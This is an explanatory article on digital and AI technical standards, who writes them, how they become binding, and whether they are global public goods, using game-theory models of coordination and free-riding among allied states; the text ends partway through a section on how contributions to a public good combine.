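# Common digital and AI standards as global public goods, and competition over AI among allied states

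## What are digital and AI standards, and who writes them?

A technical standard is an agreed, written specification of how something should be built, measured, tested or managed. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Digital standards let a phone bought in Seoul join a Wi-Fi network in Lisbon. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer, mostly dating from the 2020s. They range from how a model connects to a calendar to what a developer must do on finding that a model could help someone make a weapon.

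Anyone can follow such a specification once it exists, including firms and countries that did nothing to produce it. But producing it takes years of expert work, and a developer that follows it may have to spend money or lose its lead over a rival. Developers compete for markets, and governments, even allied ones, compete for advantage. So a standard that would help everybody may never appear, may split into rival versions, or may go unused. How serious these problems are depends on the kind of standard, who writes it, and what makes anybody follow it.

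### Four kinds of standard

An interoperability standard lets different systems work together. The classic example is TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that underlies the internet. The Internet Protocol gives each machine an address and fixes the format of the small packets in which data travel. The Transmission Control Protocol numbers the data so that the receiving machine can put them back in order and request any that are missing. Neither protocol depends on the type of machine or the meaning of the data. Tassey (1999), in *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets*, explained that interoperability is valuable because competitors can innovate on either side of a standard interface and buyers can choose the best component on each side.

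The Model Context Protocol does a similar job for AI. A language model only produces text, so it needs a connection to another program to search a database or send an email. If developers build a separate connector for every pairing, ten AI applications and a hundred tools need a thousand connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 110. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the protocol in late 2024. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), a year later more than 10,000 public servers offered tools or data through the protocol, and the competing products ChatGPT and Gemini had adopted it.

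Measurement and testing standards specify how to carry out a measurement or test so that different testers' results can be compared. In AI, they apply to model evaluations, which consist of a set of tasks and a method for scoring the answers. Scores depend heavily on choices that a reader never sees, such as the wording of the prompts. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by a network of government testing institutes, recommends scoring every model the same way but allows prompts to vary where necessary, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do. It also recommends that evaluators check automatic grading, which is often done by another language model, against human judgement on a sample of answers, and allow for the chance that a model saw the test questions in training. Following these practices makes results more comparable but does not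 make a model safer.

A management standard applies to an organisation rather than to its products. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), which ISO describes as the first international standard for an AI management system. It requires an organisation to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and impact of its AI systems, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It does not set a minimum score for models, so two companies that follow the procedure can both conform even if one sells a far more dangerous model than the other.

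A safety standard sets how developers must test for risks, limit them or report them. A typical one sets a threshold and the consequence of crossing it. For example, if tests show that a model gives a novice serious help towards a biological weapon, the developer may not release it until certain safeguards are in place. Such a rule depends on a measurement standard, because without an agreed test, two developers can each report that their model is below the threshold and mean different things. The choice of threshold also depends on how much risk its writers are willing to accept. For this reason, Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, thought that setting thresholds for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) was a suitable task for a small group of like-minded governments.

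Other writers classify standards differently. Fort, for example, lists terminology standards separately. These standards matter in practice. ISO/IEC 42001 takes much of its vocabulary from an earlier standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and would be hard to audit without it.

### Who writes them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations in Geneva. Their members are national bodies, one for each country, such as the British Standards Institution, and each has an equal vote. ISO and IEC run a joint AI committee, SC 42. *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (Diab, 2023), by the committee's chair, reports 37 participating countries, 23 observers and about 250 experts as of October 2023.

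Two other international organisations matter for AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency. Fort reports the complaint that its loose procedures let politically motivated proposals through. Some large American companies have left. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional association behind the Wi-Fi standards, has members instead of national delegations, and a disproportionate share of its participants are American. *Small yards, big tents* (Kerry, 2024) counts about 20 standards on AI and machine learning that the IEEE had developed by early 2024.

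Europe has two standards bodies of its own, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national bodies of 34 countries. The European Commission can ask them for a "harmonised standard", which overrides national ones within the European Union (EU). In the United States, industry writes most standards, under a non-profit umbrella body, the American National Standards Institute. The government's own standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mainly convenes others and provides measurement science. In July, Defense One (2026) described one of its newer offerings, a voluntary testing programme in which NIST supplies AI developers with unseen data and common scoring. In China, as Kerry recounts, state agencies direct the system and organise companies to do the technical work.

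An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops testing methods. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, belongs to a network with counterparts in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the network, which Britain coordinates, had dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. These institutes are generally more like laboratories than regulators, and they publish guidance.

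The American institute is part of NIST and has also changed its name. As the US AI Safety Institute, it drafted guidelines for developers on managing the misuse of their models, and NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments on a second draft until March 2025. It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by autumn 2026 it was appearing under the initials CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. The centre still did some drafting, and later that month it requested comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

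Companies also write standards, alone or in groups. Anthropic handed the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the non-profit Linux Foundation. The group had 305 member organisations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). That same month, the data company Scale published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the American centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

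The leading developers also publish their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These contain thresholds and safeguards much like those in a safety standard. But a single company writes each framework and can rewrite it, so the frameworks are not "agreed", as the definition requires.

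### From proposal to publication

Procedures differ between standards bodies, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds the same six main stages in all of them. ISO/IEC 42001 went through the longest-established of these procedures. Some of that procedure's time periods and thresholds have since changed. The figures here come from the current rules, ISO/IEC (2026), except those for 42001 itself.

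A national body, or one of a few other eligible parties, first proposes a new project. The committee's participating members then have 12 weeks to vote on it. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the approving countries must also supply experts. A "no" vote without a written reason does not count. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* dates the start of work on the AI management standard to 26 August 2020.

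A working group then writes the draft. According to ISO, the group's members act as independent experts, not as national delegates. When they agree on a text, it goes to the whole committee, which must answer every comment it receives. The chair decides when there is consensus, which the rules define as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues", a weaker requirement than unanimity. The chair must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection but need not succeed, and the objector can appeal.

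Next, every national body, whether or not it is on the committee, has 12 weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. 42001 reached this stage in November 2022, and anybody with a free account on the British body's website could comment until 2 January 2023. To pass, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. The second condition is harder to meet. If all 37 participating countries vote and nobody else does, 25 votes in favour are enough for the first condition, but the 12 against are nearly a third of the total, so the draft needs 28 votes in favour to pass.

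If the committee makes technical changes after that, a final draft goes to one more vote under the same two conditions. Voting on the final draft of 42001 ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, and the standard was published on 18 December. The process took almost 40 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, three weeks after the enquiry draft appeared. Under the 2026 rules, a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months lapses unless it obtains an extension. 42001 would have needed an extension if the 36 months were counted from August 2020.

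An industry protocol develops faster because countries don't vote on it. Working groups and written enhancement proposals shape the Model Context Protocol, according to its *2026 MCP roadmap*. One version came out in November 2025. The next is dated July 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes it as a break with the earlier design.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. A legislature can make it binding by copying it into a statute or citing it, after which a breach of the standard is a breach of the law. With the final draft of *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), ISO and IEC reminded the national bodies that regulations might one day refer to such a text.

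The EU encourages companies to follow standards without requiring them to. Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the law. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its approach meets those requirements. Kerry adds that the EU's AI Act gives the Commission a limited power to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies do not produce the standards needed.

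CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 without modification on 13 March 2026. The national standards bodies of all 34 CEN countries had until September to give it the status of a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Adoption alone does not require companies in those countries to follow the standard.

Buyers can make a standard binding in practice even when no law requires it. If a health ministry accepts bids only from firms certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a supplier that wants the work has little choice but to get certified. The American centre at NIST asked procurement specialists, among others, to comment on its guide to automated testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

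Private contracts work the same way. In Tassey's example, a carmaker with a new engine specifies the minimum lubricating properties the engine needs, and oil companies then compete on price at that minimum or offer something better. A bank buying AI software can likewise write a testing standard into its contract, and the software firm may pass the requirement on to its model supplier.

### Rivalry, exclusion and free-riding

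Where no law or contract applies, people have to want to produce a standard and keep to it. Economists analyse that kind of problem with two properties of goods. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if somebody can practicably shut out those who don't pay or don't qualify. Together the two properties give four boxes:

| | Easy to shut people out | Hard to shut people out |
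|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: a sandwich | Common good: the fish in a lake where anyone may fish |
| **One person's use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema | Public good: the light of a street lamp |

Suppose the lamp costs £600 and is worth £50 to each of the 20 households on a lane. Together they value it at £1,000, so they should buy it. If they split the cost equally, each would pay £30 and come out £20 ahead. But no household will spend £600 alone for a benefit of £50, and one that expects its neighbours to cover the bill does best by paying nothing, because it will get the light anyway. Enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding. If enough households try this, the lane will have no lamp.

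The lake has a different problem. Nobody needs to provide the fish, but each angler's catch leaves fewer for the others, and without a limit the stock may collapse. The cinema prevents free-riding by admitting only people with tickets. This also excludes people who can't afford one, even when there are empty seats and letting them in would take nothing away from the other viewers.

A town council can pay for a street lamp with a tax. Global public goods, which benefit people in most or all countries, are harder to fund because there is no world government to tax people for them. The eradication of smallpox, for example, depended on voluntary contributions from governments. Tassey thought that standards have "considerable public good content", but others dispute this.

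A good can also move from one category to another. Television broadcasts were once a public good, because anyone with an aerial could watch any broadcast within range, and one more viewer took nothing from the others. They became a club good when broadcasters learned to scramble the signal and sell decoders, although the programmes did not change.

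## In what sense is a common standard a public good?

Economists have described standards as public goods since at least the 1980s, and in 2024 groups of scientists and officials began to say the same of AI safety. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "standard", which can refer to the text of a specification, its wide adoption, or sometimes the protection that adoption gives. Each can be non-rival or non-excludable even if the others are not.

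### The economists' case

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger published "Standards as Public, Collective and Private Goods" in 1983. Its definition of a public good, which Bunduchi, Williams and Graham quote in *Between public and private* (2004), rests on the same two properties, non-rivalry and non-excludability. The title suggests that a group may share other standards, or one owner may control them. The article gained new relevance after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, when governments tried to agree on international standards in areas from bank supervision to economic data. Eichengreen listed it in *Charles Kindleberger, Comparative Political Economy* among the works whose significance was only then becoming clear.

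Units of time show why such goods need a sponsor. People once divided day and night into twelve hours each, so the length of an hour changed with the seasons. Few people care how long an hour is, provided everyone uses the same one. But Besen and Saloner (1988), in *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services*, noted that each person gains too little from a common system to pay for creating it, so governments usually have to step in. They also observed that when a standard gives nobody an advantage over competitors, agreement should be easy, but the temptation to leave the work to others is greatest.

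Tassey applied the argument to manufacturing. A chip maker must measure circuit lines far thinner than a hair, so it calibrates its equipment against a small plate marked with lines of known width. A national laboratory certifies the plate with a laser instrument, which depends on the basic standard of length. That basic standard has so many uses that Tassey counted it as a pure public good, which government provides entirely. The industry's own measurement methods benefit fewer people, and industry and government often share the cost. Tassey contrasted both with standards for a part of the product itself, such as a personal computer's operating system. One firm can own such a standard and profit from others' dependence on it.

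A shared method for scoring AI models resembles the chip industry's measurement methods, since it favours no developer if it is well designed. A protocol that connects models to other software is closer to the operating system. Anthropic could have kept control of the Model Context Protocol, but made it more of a public good by handing it to a foundation.

Poor standards can be expensive. Tassey cites an estimate that incompatible engineering data cost the American car industry and its suppliers about $1 billion a year in the late 1990s. More than four-fifths of that went on correcting or recreating files.

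### The text

The text of a standard is clearly non-rival, because one company's use of it doesn't reduce what is available to others. Whether it is excludable depends on its owner, who can publish it openly, sell it or restrict it to members.

Being able to read a standard doesn't necessarily give someone a say in it. Bunduchi and colleagues studied Origo, a consortium that wrote data standards for Britain's life insurance and pensions industry. Anyone could join for an annual fee. Independent financial advisers made up 28% of its 410 members, and insurance companies only 6%. But the 19 insurers that paid a much larger sponsorship fee set the business priorities. Insurers also held eight of the 15 seats in the group that set technical strategy, while the advisers held none.

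This matters to firms that did not help write the standard, because a standard costs more to follow the further it is from what a firm already makes. A company can have free access to the text and still face an expensive redesign that rivals avoid because their products are already closer to the standard. For this reason, some of the economists whom Bunduchi and colleagues review classify consortium standards as club goods. Bunduchi and colleagues add, in the consortia's favour, that a standard is more likely to be used if it is written around its users' interests.

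The finished text of a standard may be non-rival, but choosing what goes into it is a contest that some firms win and others lose, even when an official committee decides. This is because only one version can become the common standard. *A Duopoly Model of Technological Externalities* (Berg, 1993) assumes that a firm's costs rise when it departs from the version it prefers. *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry* (Berg, 1988) gives the example of a computer connector, where deciding what each pin does can favour one manufacturer, much as a government favours a broadcaster by giving it a radio frequency.

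### Adoption

Even a freely available specification is of little use if nobody follows it. Berg (1989), in *Technical Standards as Public Goods*, took examples from radio and television. When manufacturers choose the same standard, people who own receivers can pick up more broadcasts, their sets are less likely to become obsolete soon, and the whole market grows. Each firm's choice therefore has an externality, an effect on people who had no part in that choice.

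An invented example shows how this can leave adoption too low. Ten firms use a protocol, and each link between two users is worth £1 a year to each firm. An eleventh firm would gain £10 a year by joining, and the other ten would gain £1 each, so its joining is worth £20 a year in all. If switching costs it £12 a year, it will stay out, even though the eleven firms together would be £8 a year better off if it joined.

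Adoption is thus more than non-rival, because every new user makes the protocol more valuable to the others. It is less clearly non-excludable, because a firm normally has to become compatible to get the benefit of compatibility, whereas anyone who walks past a street lamp gets its light. The exceptions include the "gateway" technologies described in Berg's 1988 paper, which connect systems that follow different standards. The rotary converter, patented in 1887, turned direct current into alternating current and back, so electricity companies could link their networks without agreeing on a standard. Software that translates between two AI protocols could similarly make a developer that had adopted only one of them compatible with the other.

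A powerful firm can also keep others out. In the 1980s the software company Ashton-Tate tried to stop its database language from becoming an industry standard, because rivals could then have sold compatible products. Besen and Saloner also report that IBM and the network operator Telenet were reluctant to adopt a common electronic mail standard, which would have let their subscribers leave more easily. In Europe, demand for the standard was strong enough that American suppliers apparently had to support it.

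### Protection

Safety standards can protect people who never use the technology. Suppose a developer follows one, finds that its new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and holds the model back until its safeguards work. The delay protects non-users in countries with no AI industry as much as it protects the developer's customers. Lowering one person's risk of infection does not raise anyone else's, and the developer cannot withhold the benefit from people who do not pay.

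*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets may supply too little safety because a company bears the cost of its precautions but cannot capture most of the benefit. Governments are also tempted to free-ride.

But plenty of AI safety is an ordinary product feature. A hospital that buys a carefully tested diagnostic system protects its own patients, and it may pay extra for the testing, as car buyers do for good brakes. The public-good argument is strongest where the harm would fall on third parties, as with an epidemic, an attack on a shared network or a system that nobody can control. A single standard may cover both kinds of harm, in which case buyers will pay developers for only part of what it requires.

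A well-written standard does not guarantee that developers will adopt it, or that adopting it will protect the public. A firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001, for example, can still release a dangerous model. A developer that follows strict private rules may also protect millions of people without any common standard. How much protection everyone gets also depends on how the contributions of different developers combine.

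### Fees, patents and secret results

ISO and the national standards bodies sell most of their documents, including 42001, and the income helps fund their work. Charging for a document makes it a club good, like a film in a half-empty cinema. But copyright covers a standard's wording, not the procedure it describes, so a firm can learn what 42001 requires from a course or a consultant and follow it without buying a copy. The fee hardly matters to a large developer, but it may deter a student or a small company in a poor country. The fee is hardest to defend when a law refers to the standard, because people must then pay to read what the law requires of them.

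Patents exclude more effectively. If the only way to meet a specification is to use a patented invention, a company that reads the text for free and follows it exactly can still be sued. Official standards bodies try to prevent this by asking patent holders to promise to license such inventions to anyone at a reasonable fee. Courts in the United States have let companies that implement a standard rely on these promises even though they were not parties to them. The promises bring the standard closer to being a public good, but a volunteer project that gives its software away may have no income to pay even a reasonable fee.

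Test results are a harder case, because a testing method can be open to everybody while the scores are kept secret. The scores are non-rival, since any number of people could read them, but whoever holds them can easily exclude others. Holders have legitimate reasons to withhold results. A detailed account of how a model helped a tester plan an attack might help a real attacker, and a company may want to protect its trade secrets.

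The test questions are an even odder case, because publishing them can use them up. Once they are in a model's training data, the test is less useful to every other user. In that respect the questions are more like the fish in the lake than the light of the lamp. This is one reason for NIST to supply developers with unseen data.

Tests can protect the public even when their results are kept secret. If a government institute privately tells a developer about a flaw and the developer repairs it, everyone exposed to the model is safer, including people who never hear of the test. But a second developer with the same flaw learns nothing, and outsiders cannot check whether either company met the standard. A government that hoped to rely on an ally's tests would have to accept the results without checking them. By November 2026 this was a practical worry, because the American testing centre had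 stopped publishing its research.

### Four statements about AI

Between July and September 2024, four groups applied the idea of a global public good to AI. Blomquist and colleagues, from institutions in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, compared the four uses in an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report. They found that each group meant something different by the term.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists from China and the West. At the Venice meeting, the scientists called on governments to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". They wanted agreements and institutions for emergencies, a framework for assuring that AI systems are safe, and funds for independent research on safety and how to verify it. Blomquist and colleagues read the statement as treating safety protocols and verification methods as the public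 good. But the sentence they quote applies the term to safety itself, which the protocols are meant to achieve.

The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed during the UN General Assembly, is about scientific understanding of AI. Blomquist and colleagues see its public good as shared knowledge of what AI can do and what risks it carries, which grows as more countries contribute. They also say the declaration promotes AI itself as a global public good. That is a much larger claim, because access to an AI system takes computers and electricity, and its owner can cut people off.

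The Chinese working report *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, treats safety as one part of good governance, alongside reliability and fairness. Blomquist and colleagues interpret the public good in the report as the capacity to govern AI, which countries can build by learning from each other's policies, as they have done in aviation and nuclear safety.

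The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI has the longest list of public goods. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, describes pooling scientific knowledge as "joint investment in a global public good" and recommends an international scientific panel, an exchange for AI standards, a network for training and a global fund. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that the body treats knowledge, standards, institutional capacity and infrastructure all as public goods.

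Of these candidates, protection from harms that cross borders fits the economic definition best. Published knowledge fits too, although a reader needs training to use it. The capacity to govern fits only partly. A country can copy another's procedure for handling AI incidents, but the few experts who know how to run it cannot work in two ministries at once. Computing infrastructure is not a public good in this sense, because a processor busy with one job is unavailable for another and its owner decides who may use it. Governments may have excellent reasons to pay for computers in poorer countries, but those reasons have to be fairness or development.

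Blomquist and colleagues address much of this by distinguishing a good from the tools that help to provide it. For example, an agreement to cut emissions is a tool for providing a stable climate, which is a public good. Likewise, safe and controllable AI can be a public good even if some of the standards, tests and expertise behind it are scarce or restricted. On this view, a safety standard matters mainly for the protection it helps to produce, so making it widely available is not enough if developers don't follow it.

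### Who is responsible, and what can they share?

Blomquist and colleagues also have doubts about their own framing, including the concern that a duty everyone shares may go undone. Only a few companies and governments control the development of frontier models, and critics can now name them and demand that they act. If safety becomes the whole world's responsibility, those few may find it easier to wait for others to act.

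The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that the economic definition of a public good has little to do with who provides it. Clean water in a river benefits the whole valley, but the law can still make the chemical works upstream pay for the filter. The UN's climate convention similarly gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities".

Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with national and regional rules, which make clear who must do what. Nuclear safety developed this way. The Three Mile Island accident led to reforms in the United States that later contributed to international standards. They also say a powerful state might gain enough from safety to provide much of it alone, but warn that such a state could make its rivals race harder.

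These are good answers to the logical objection, but the political risk remains because declarations seldom say who is responsible for the work. For example, the scientists in Venice wrote, "Collectively, we must prepare," which assigns the work to no one in particular. Critics add that the language of global public goods can favour rich states.

The other doubt is about knowledge that makes AI both safer and more capable. Research into what happens inside a model may help an overseer catch dangerous behaviour and also help a developer build a stronger model. A government that shares such work globally also gives it to its competitors. Companies can also describe ordinary product improvements as safety research, a practice known as "safety-washing".

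Blomquist and colleagues reply that much safety work can be separated from capability research. They list tools that detect harmful content, procedures for responding to incidents, access controls and mechanisms for shutting a system down. They consider alignment research, which studies how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, still hard to separate from capabilities. Evaluation falls into both categories, because a checklist for testers reveals little, but a test that needs a sophisticated AI system to run or mark it may advance the technology being tested.

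They propose trusted intermediaries and selective disclosure for entangled work, so that developers can learn a safety principle without receiving every technical detail. This could make sharing acceptable to rival governments, but the details would then be a club good, and somebody would have to decide who gets access to them.

The way a standard is written can also help. Tassey distinguishes standards that prescribe a design from those that prescribe a level of performance and leave the method open. A performance standard could require a model to withstand a certain kind of attack without revealing how any developer achieves it, so publishing the standard would give away far less than publishing the technique. But a developer that did not know how to meet the standard would need help from one that did, which would again raise the problem of sharing the technique.

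Companies may also do less safety research if governments expect them to give it away. Public funding is the obvious remedy for work with wide benefits and no prospect of sales, and governments provide basic measurement standards this way. It is less obvious who should pay for research that also improves a company's products, and Blomquist and colleagues leave that question to further work.

### "Digital public goods"

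The similar-sounding term "digital public goods" comes from development policy and means something different. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses it for open-source software, data, standards and content that meet certain safeguards and advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies them, and work is under way to adapt its criteria to AI. As of the 2026 report, no AI system had formally qualified.

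An open standard can therefore be a digital public good, but most digital public goods are not standards. Free health-records software and openly licensed AI models, for example, are tools rather than agreed specifications that other developers have committed to follow. Many safety standards would not qualify as digital public goods, because their publishers charge for them or restrict copying.

The label also depends on a licence and a purpose, whereas the economic definition depends on who can use a thing and whether their use leaves less for others. In a foreword to the report, Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, warns that a system can be formally open but still out of reach for most people, because the necessary data, computers and expertise are elsewhere. For example, a rural school may have the right to run a model but lack a computer that can run it.

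Openness can work against safety. In another foreword to Stinckwich and colleagues' report, two Asian Development Bank officials note that releasing all of a system's training data and weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) may invite misuse. A developer cannot recall weights once strangers have downloaded them, and some may remove the safeguards. A common safety standard could therefore forbid the release of a model even if its licence was as open as that of any digital public good.

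## Which standards hold by themselves, and which invite free-riding?

Countries keep using the Internet Protocol without being forced to, because a country that dropped it would cut its own machines off from everyone else's. But a country that quietly relaxed a costly safety rule might gain by doing so. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) builds a theory of how countries govern standards around this difference.

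They trace it to two kinds of externality. With a network externality, each new user makes a standard more valuable to the others. This creates a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from choosing the same standard, though they may disagree about which one. With a Pigovian externality, one party's choice harms others, as a factory's smoke does. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but if all defect, all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

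### A shared protocol

Suppose two states want AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, to identify themselves to websites in the same way. Each state has its own protocol for this, and its firms have already built products around it. In each cell of the table, State A's payoff comes first.

| | State B adopts A's version | State B adopts B's version |
|---|---|---|
| **State A adopts A's version** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
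| **State A adopts B's version** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the two states settle on A's version, State B gets 2 and would rather have 3. But if B alone goes back to its own version, the systems no longer connect and B gets nothing. State A would also lose by leaving. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing, and any breach is obvious at once because the connection fails.

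Reaching the agreement is harder. If the states choose without talking, they can end up in a third equilibrium, where each picks its own version 60% of the time and so makes both versions equally good choices for the other. They then match only 48% of the time, for an average payoff of 1.2 each. Even the state that loses the negotiation gets 2, so both have good reason to negotiate, and a standards committee can be useful without any power to punish.

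Firms have similar reasons to stay with a common standard. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists easier access to foreign markets, less duplicated compliance work and less exposure to liability among the benefits of showing that a product conforms.

A self-enforcing standard is not necessarily a good one. If two states use an old protocol worth 1 to each, neither will switch alone to a new one that would be worth 3 to each if both adopted it. This reasoning does not apply to parties that gain from incompatibility, such as IBM when it resisted a common electronic mail standard.

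### Who gets their version

The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied how states made rules for international communications and concluded that power decided the outcomes. In the protocol game, both matching outcomes lie on the Pareto frontier, where one side can do better only if the other does worse. Better information can help states reach the frontier, but it cannot determine which point they should choose.

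Krasner found no international regime, or agreed set of principles and rules, for radio broadcasting across borders or for observing other countries from satellites. Power in both areas was unequal, and states disagreed about basic principles. A state with strong transmitters or good satellites could go ahead without anyone's consent. States did agree on rules for telecommunications and for dividing up the radio spectrum, where no state could get what it wanted alone. Two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, however powerful their owners are. But these rules also changed as national power shifted.

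Under these payoffs, power could work in several ways. If State A's firms release products worldwide before the talks begin, State B can only choose between payoffs of 2 and 0. If State A's home market is so large that it earns 1 even when the versions don't match, it can hold out longer than B. State A could also pay B half a unit to agree, which would leave each with 2.5. Taking turns over a series of standards would give each the same payoff on average.

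Something similar happened with the Model Context Protocol. Competitors that adopted it had to work from the existing design rather than their own, but the foundation gave them a say in how it developed.

### A costly safety rule

Now suppose the two states agree that their developers will hold back a new model until they have tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Testing takes months, and a state that skips it gets its models to market first.

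| | State B complies | State B skips the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **State A complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A skips the rule** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State B complies, State A gets 3 by complying and 4 by skipping. If State B skips, State A gets 1 by complying and 2 by skipping. Skipping is better by one unit either way, and the same is true for State B. So both skip and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 if both had complied. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reduces the dilemma to two conditions: defecting is each party's best choice whatever the others do, and everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

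Signing an agreement does not change the payoffs, so each state still gains by skipping the tests. A breach may also be hard to detect, because a model released after a careless test looks much like one released after a careful test. Arms races can have the same structure. States that would all prefer peace may still build weapons because no authority above them can enforce their promises.

Repeated interaction can help states keep to a standard. Suppose each state complies until it catches the other breaking the rule, and then stops complying for good. A state that breaks the rule gains 1 in the first round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always at least one half, the expected losses at least equal the gain, and compliance can sustain itself. If a breach goes unnoticed for one extra round, the chance has to be at least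 about 71%. Faster detection therefore makes an agreement easier to keep, even if the penalty stays the same. This logic fails if a state expects to gain a lasting lead from a single round. *The Tragedy of Productivity* treats sustained cooperation in AI development as a hypothesis.

The payoffs could also be wrong, because a state that skips the tests may be the first to suffer from its own model. If that risk reduced the payoff for being the only one to skip from 4 to 2.5, each state would prefer to comply as long as it expected the other to do so, and the problem would be whether they trusted each other to comply.

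LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, model a case of this kind, in which AI researchers can follow or ignore a proposed norm and harm threatens only if too few follow it. When enough do, everyone keeps a benefit *b*. When too few do, everyone can expect only *b*(1 − *rm*), where *r* is the perceived risk of harm and *m* is the share of the benefit that the harm would destroy. Those who follow the norm give up *cb* in both cases.

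Someone whose choice tips the group over the threshold therefore gets *b*(1 − *c*) by following the norm and *b*(1 − *rm*) by ignoring it. Following is better if *c* is less than *rm*. For example, giving up 10% of the benefit is worthwhile to avoid a 50% chance of losing 40% of it. But someone whose choice does not affect whether the group reaches the threshold can ignore the norm, avoid giving up that 10%, and lose nothing.

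People can only know whether their choice matters if they know roughly where the threshold is. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players together had to contribute enough to avert a disaster. When the threshold or the consequences of crossing it were uncertain, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Nobody knows exactly which AI capabilities would make a disaster likely, so measuring risk better might help states cooperate as well as test models.

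### Standards that contain both problems

Many standards require both coordination and restraint. A system for reporting AI accidents needs a shared vocabulary, and once countries have one they have little reason to abandon it. Mengesha cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard categories for nuclear incidents, which let countries understand each other quickly in a crisis. But a developer that reports an embarrassing accident suffers for it, while everyone else benefits from the warning. Companies may therefore not report their accidents even if their government readily adopts a standard reporting form.

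Abbott and Snidal add a second distinction, between externalities caused by technology or physical processes and those caused by governments' policies. Two governments that demand the same safety report in different formats create a coordination problem, because firms have to prepare it twice. A government that relaxes its safety rules to attract developers can create a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours.

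Abbott and Snidal expect each combination to have its own mix of private and public governance, at a national, regional or global level depending on how far the problem reaches and what institutions at that level can do. An industry foundation can maintain a protocol that its members want to keep using. It is less likely to enforce a limit that members would gain from breaking, unless some of them can seriously penalize the others.

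### Sum, weakest link and best shot

How strongly people are tempted to free-ride also depends on how their contributions combine. Economists once usually treated the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount supplied equals the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when any one person's success wins a prize for the whole community.

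With three contributors whose efforts are 8, 5 and 2, the results are very different:

| Rule | Good supplied | Where one more unit of effort helps | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 8 + 5 + 2 = 15 | Anywhere: the total becomes 16 | Joint development of tests |
| **Weakest link** | 2 | Only with the contributor at 2: the total becomes 3 | Safeguards at the least guarded developer |
| **Best shot** | 8 | Only with the contributor at 8: the total becomes 9 | A breakthrough in verification |

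The output of joint test development is close to the sum of what each participant contributes. If three government institutes write 800, 500 and 200 good test questions, together they have 1,500, and the next question should come from whichever institute can write it most cheaply. Duplicated work reduces the total, so the institutes have a reason to divide up the subjects beforehand.

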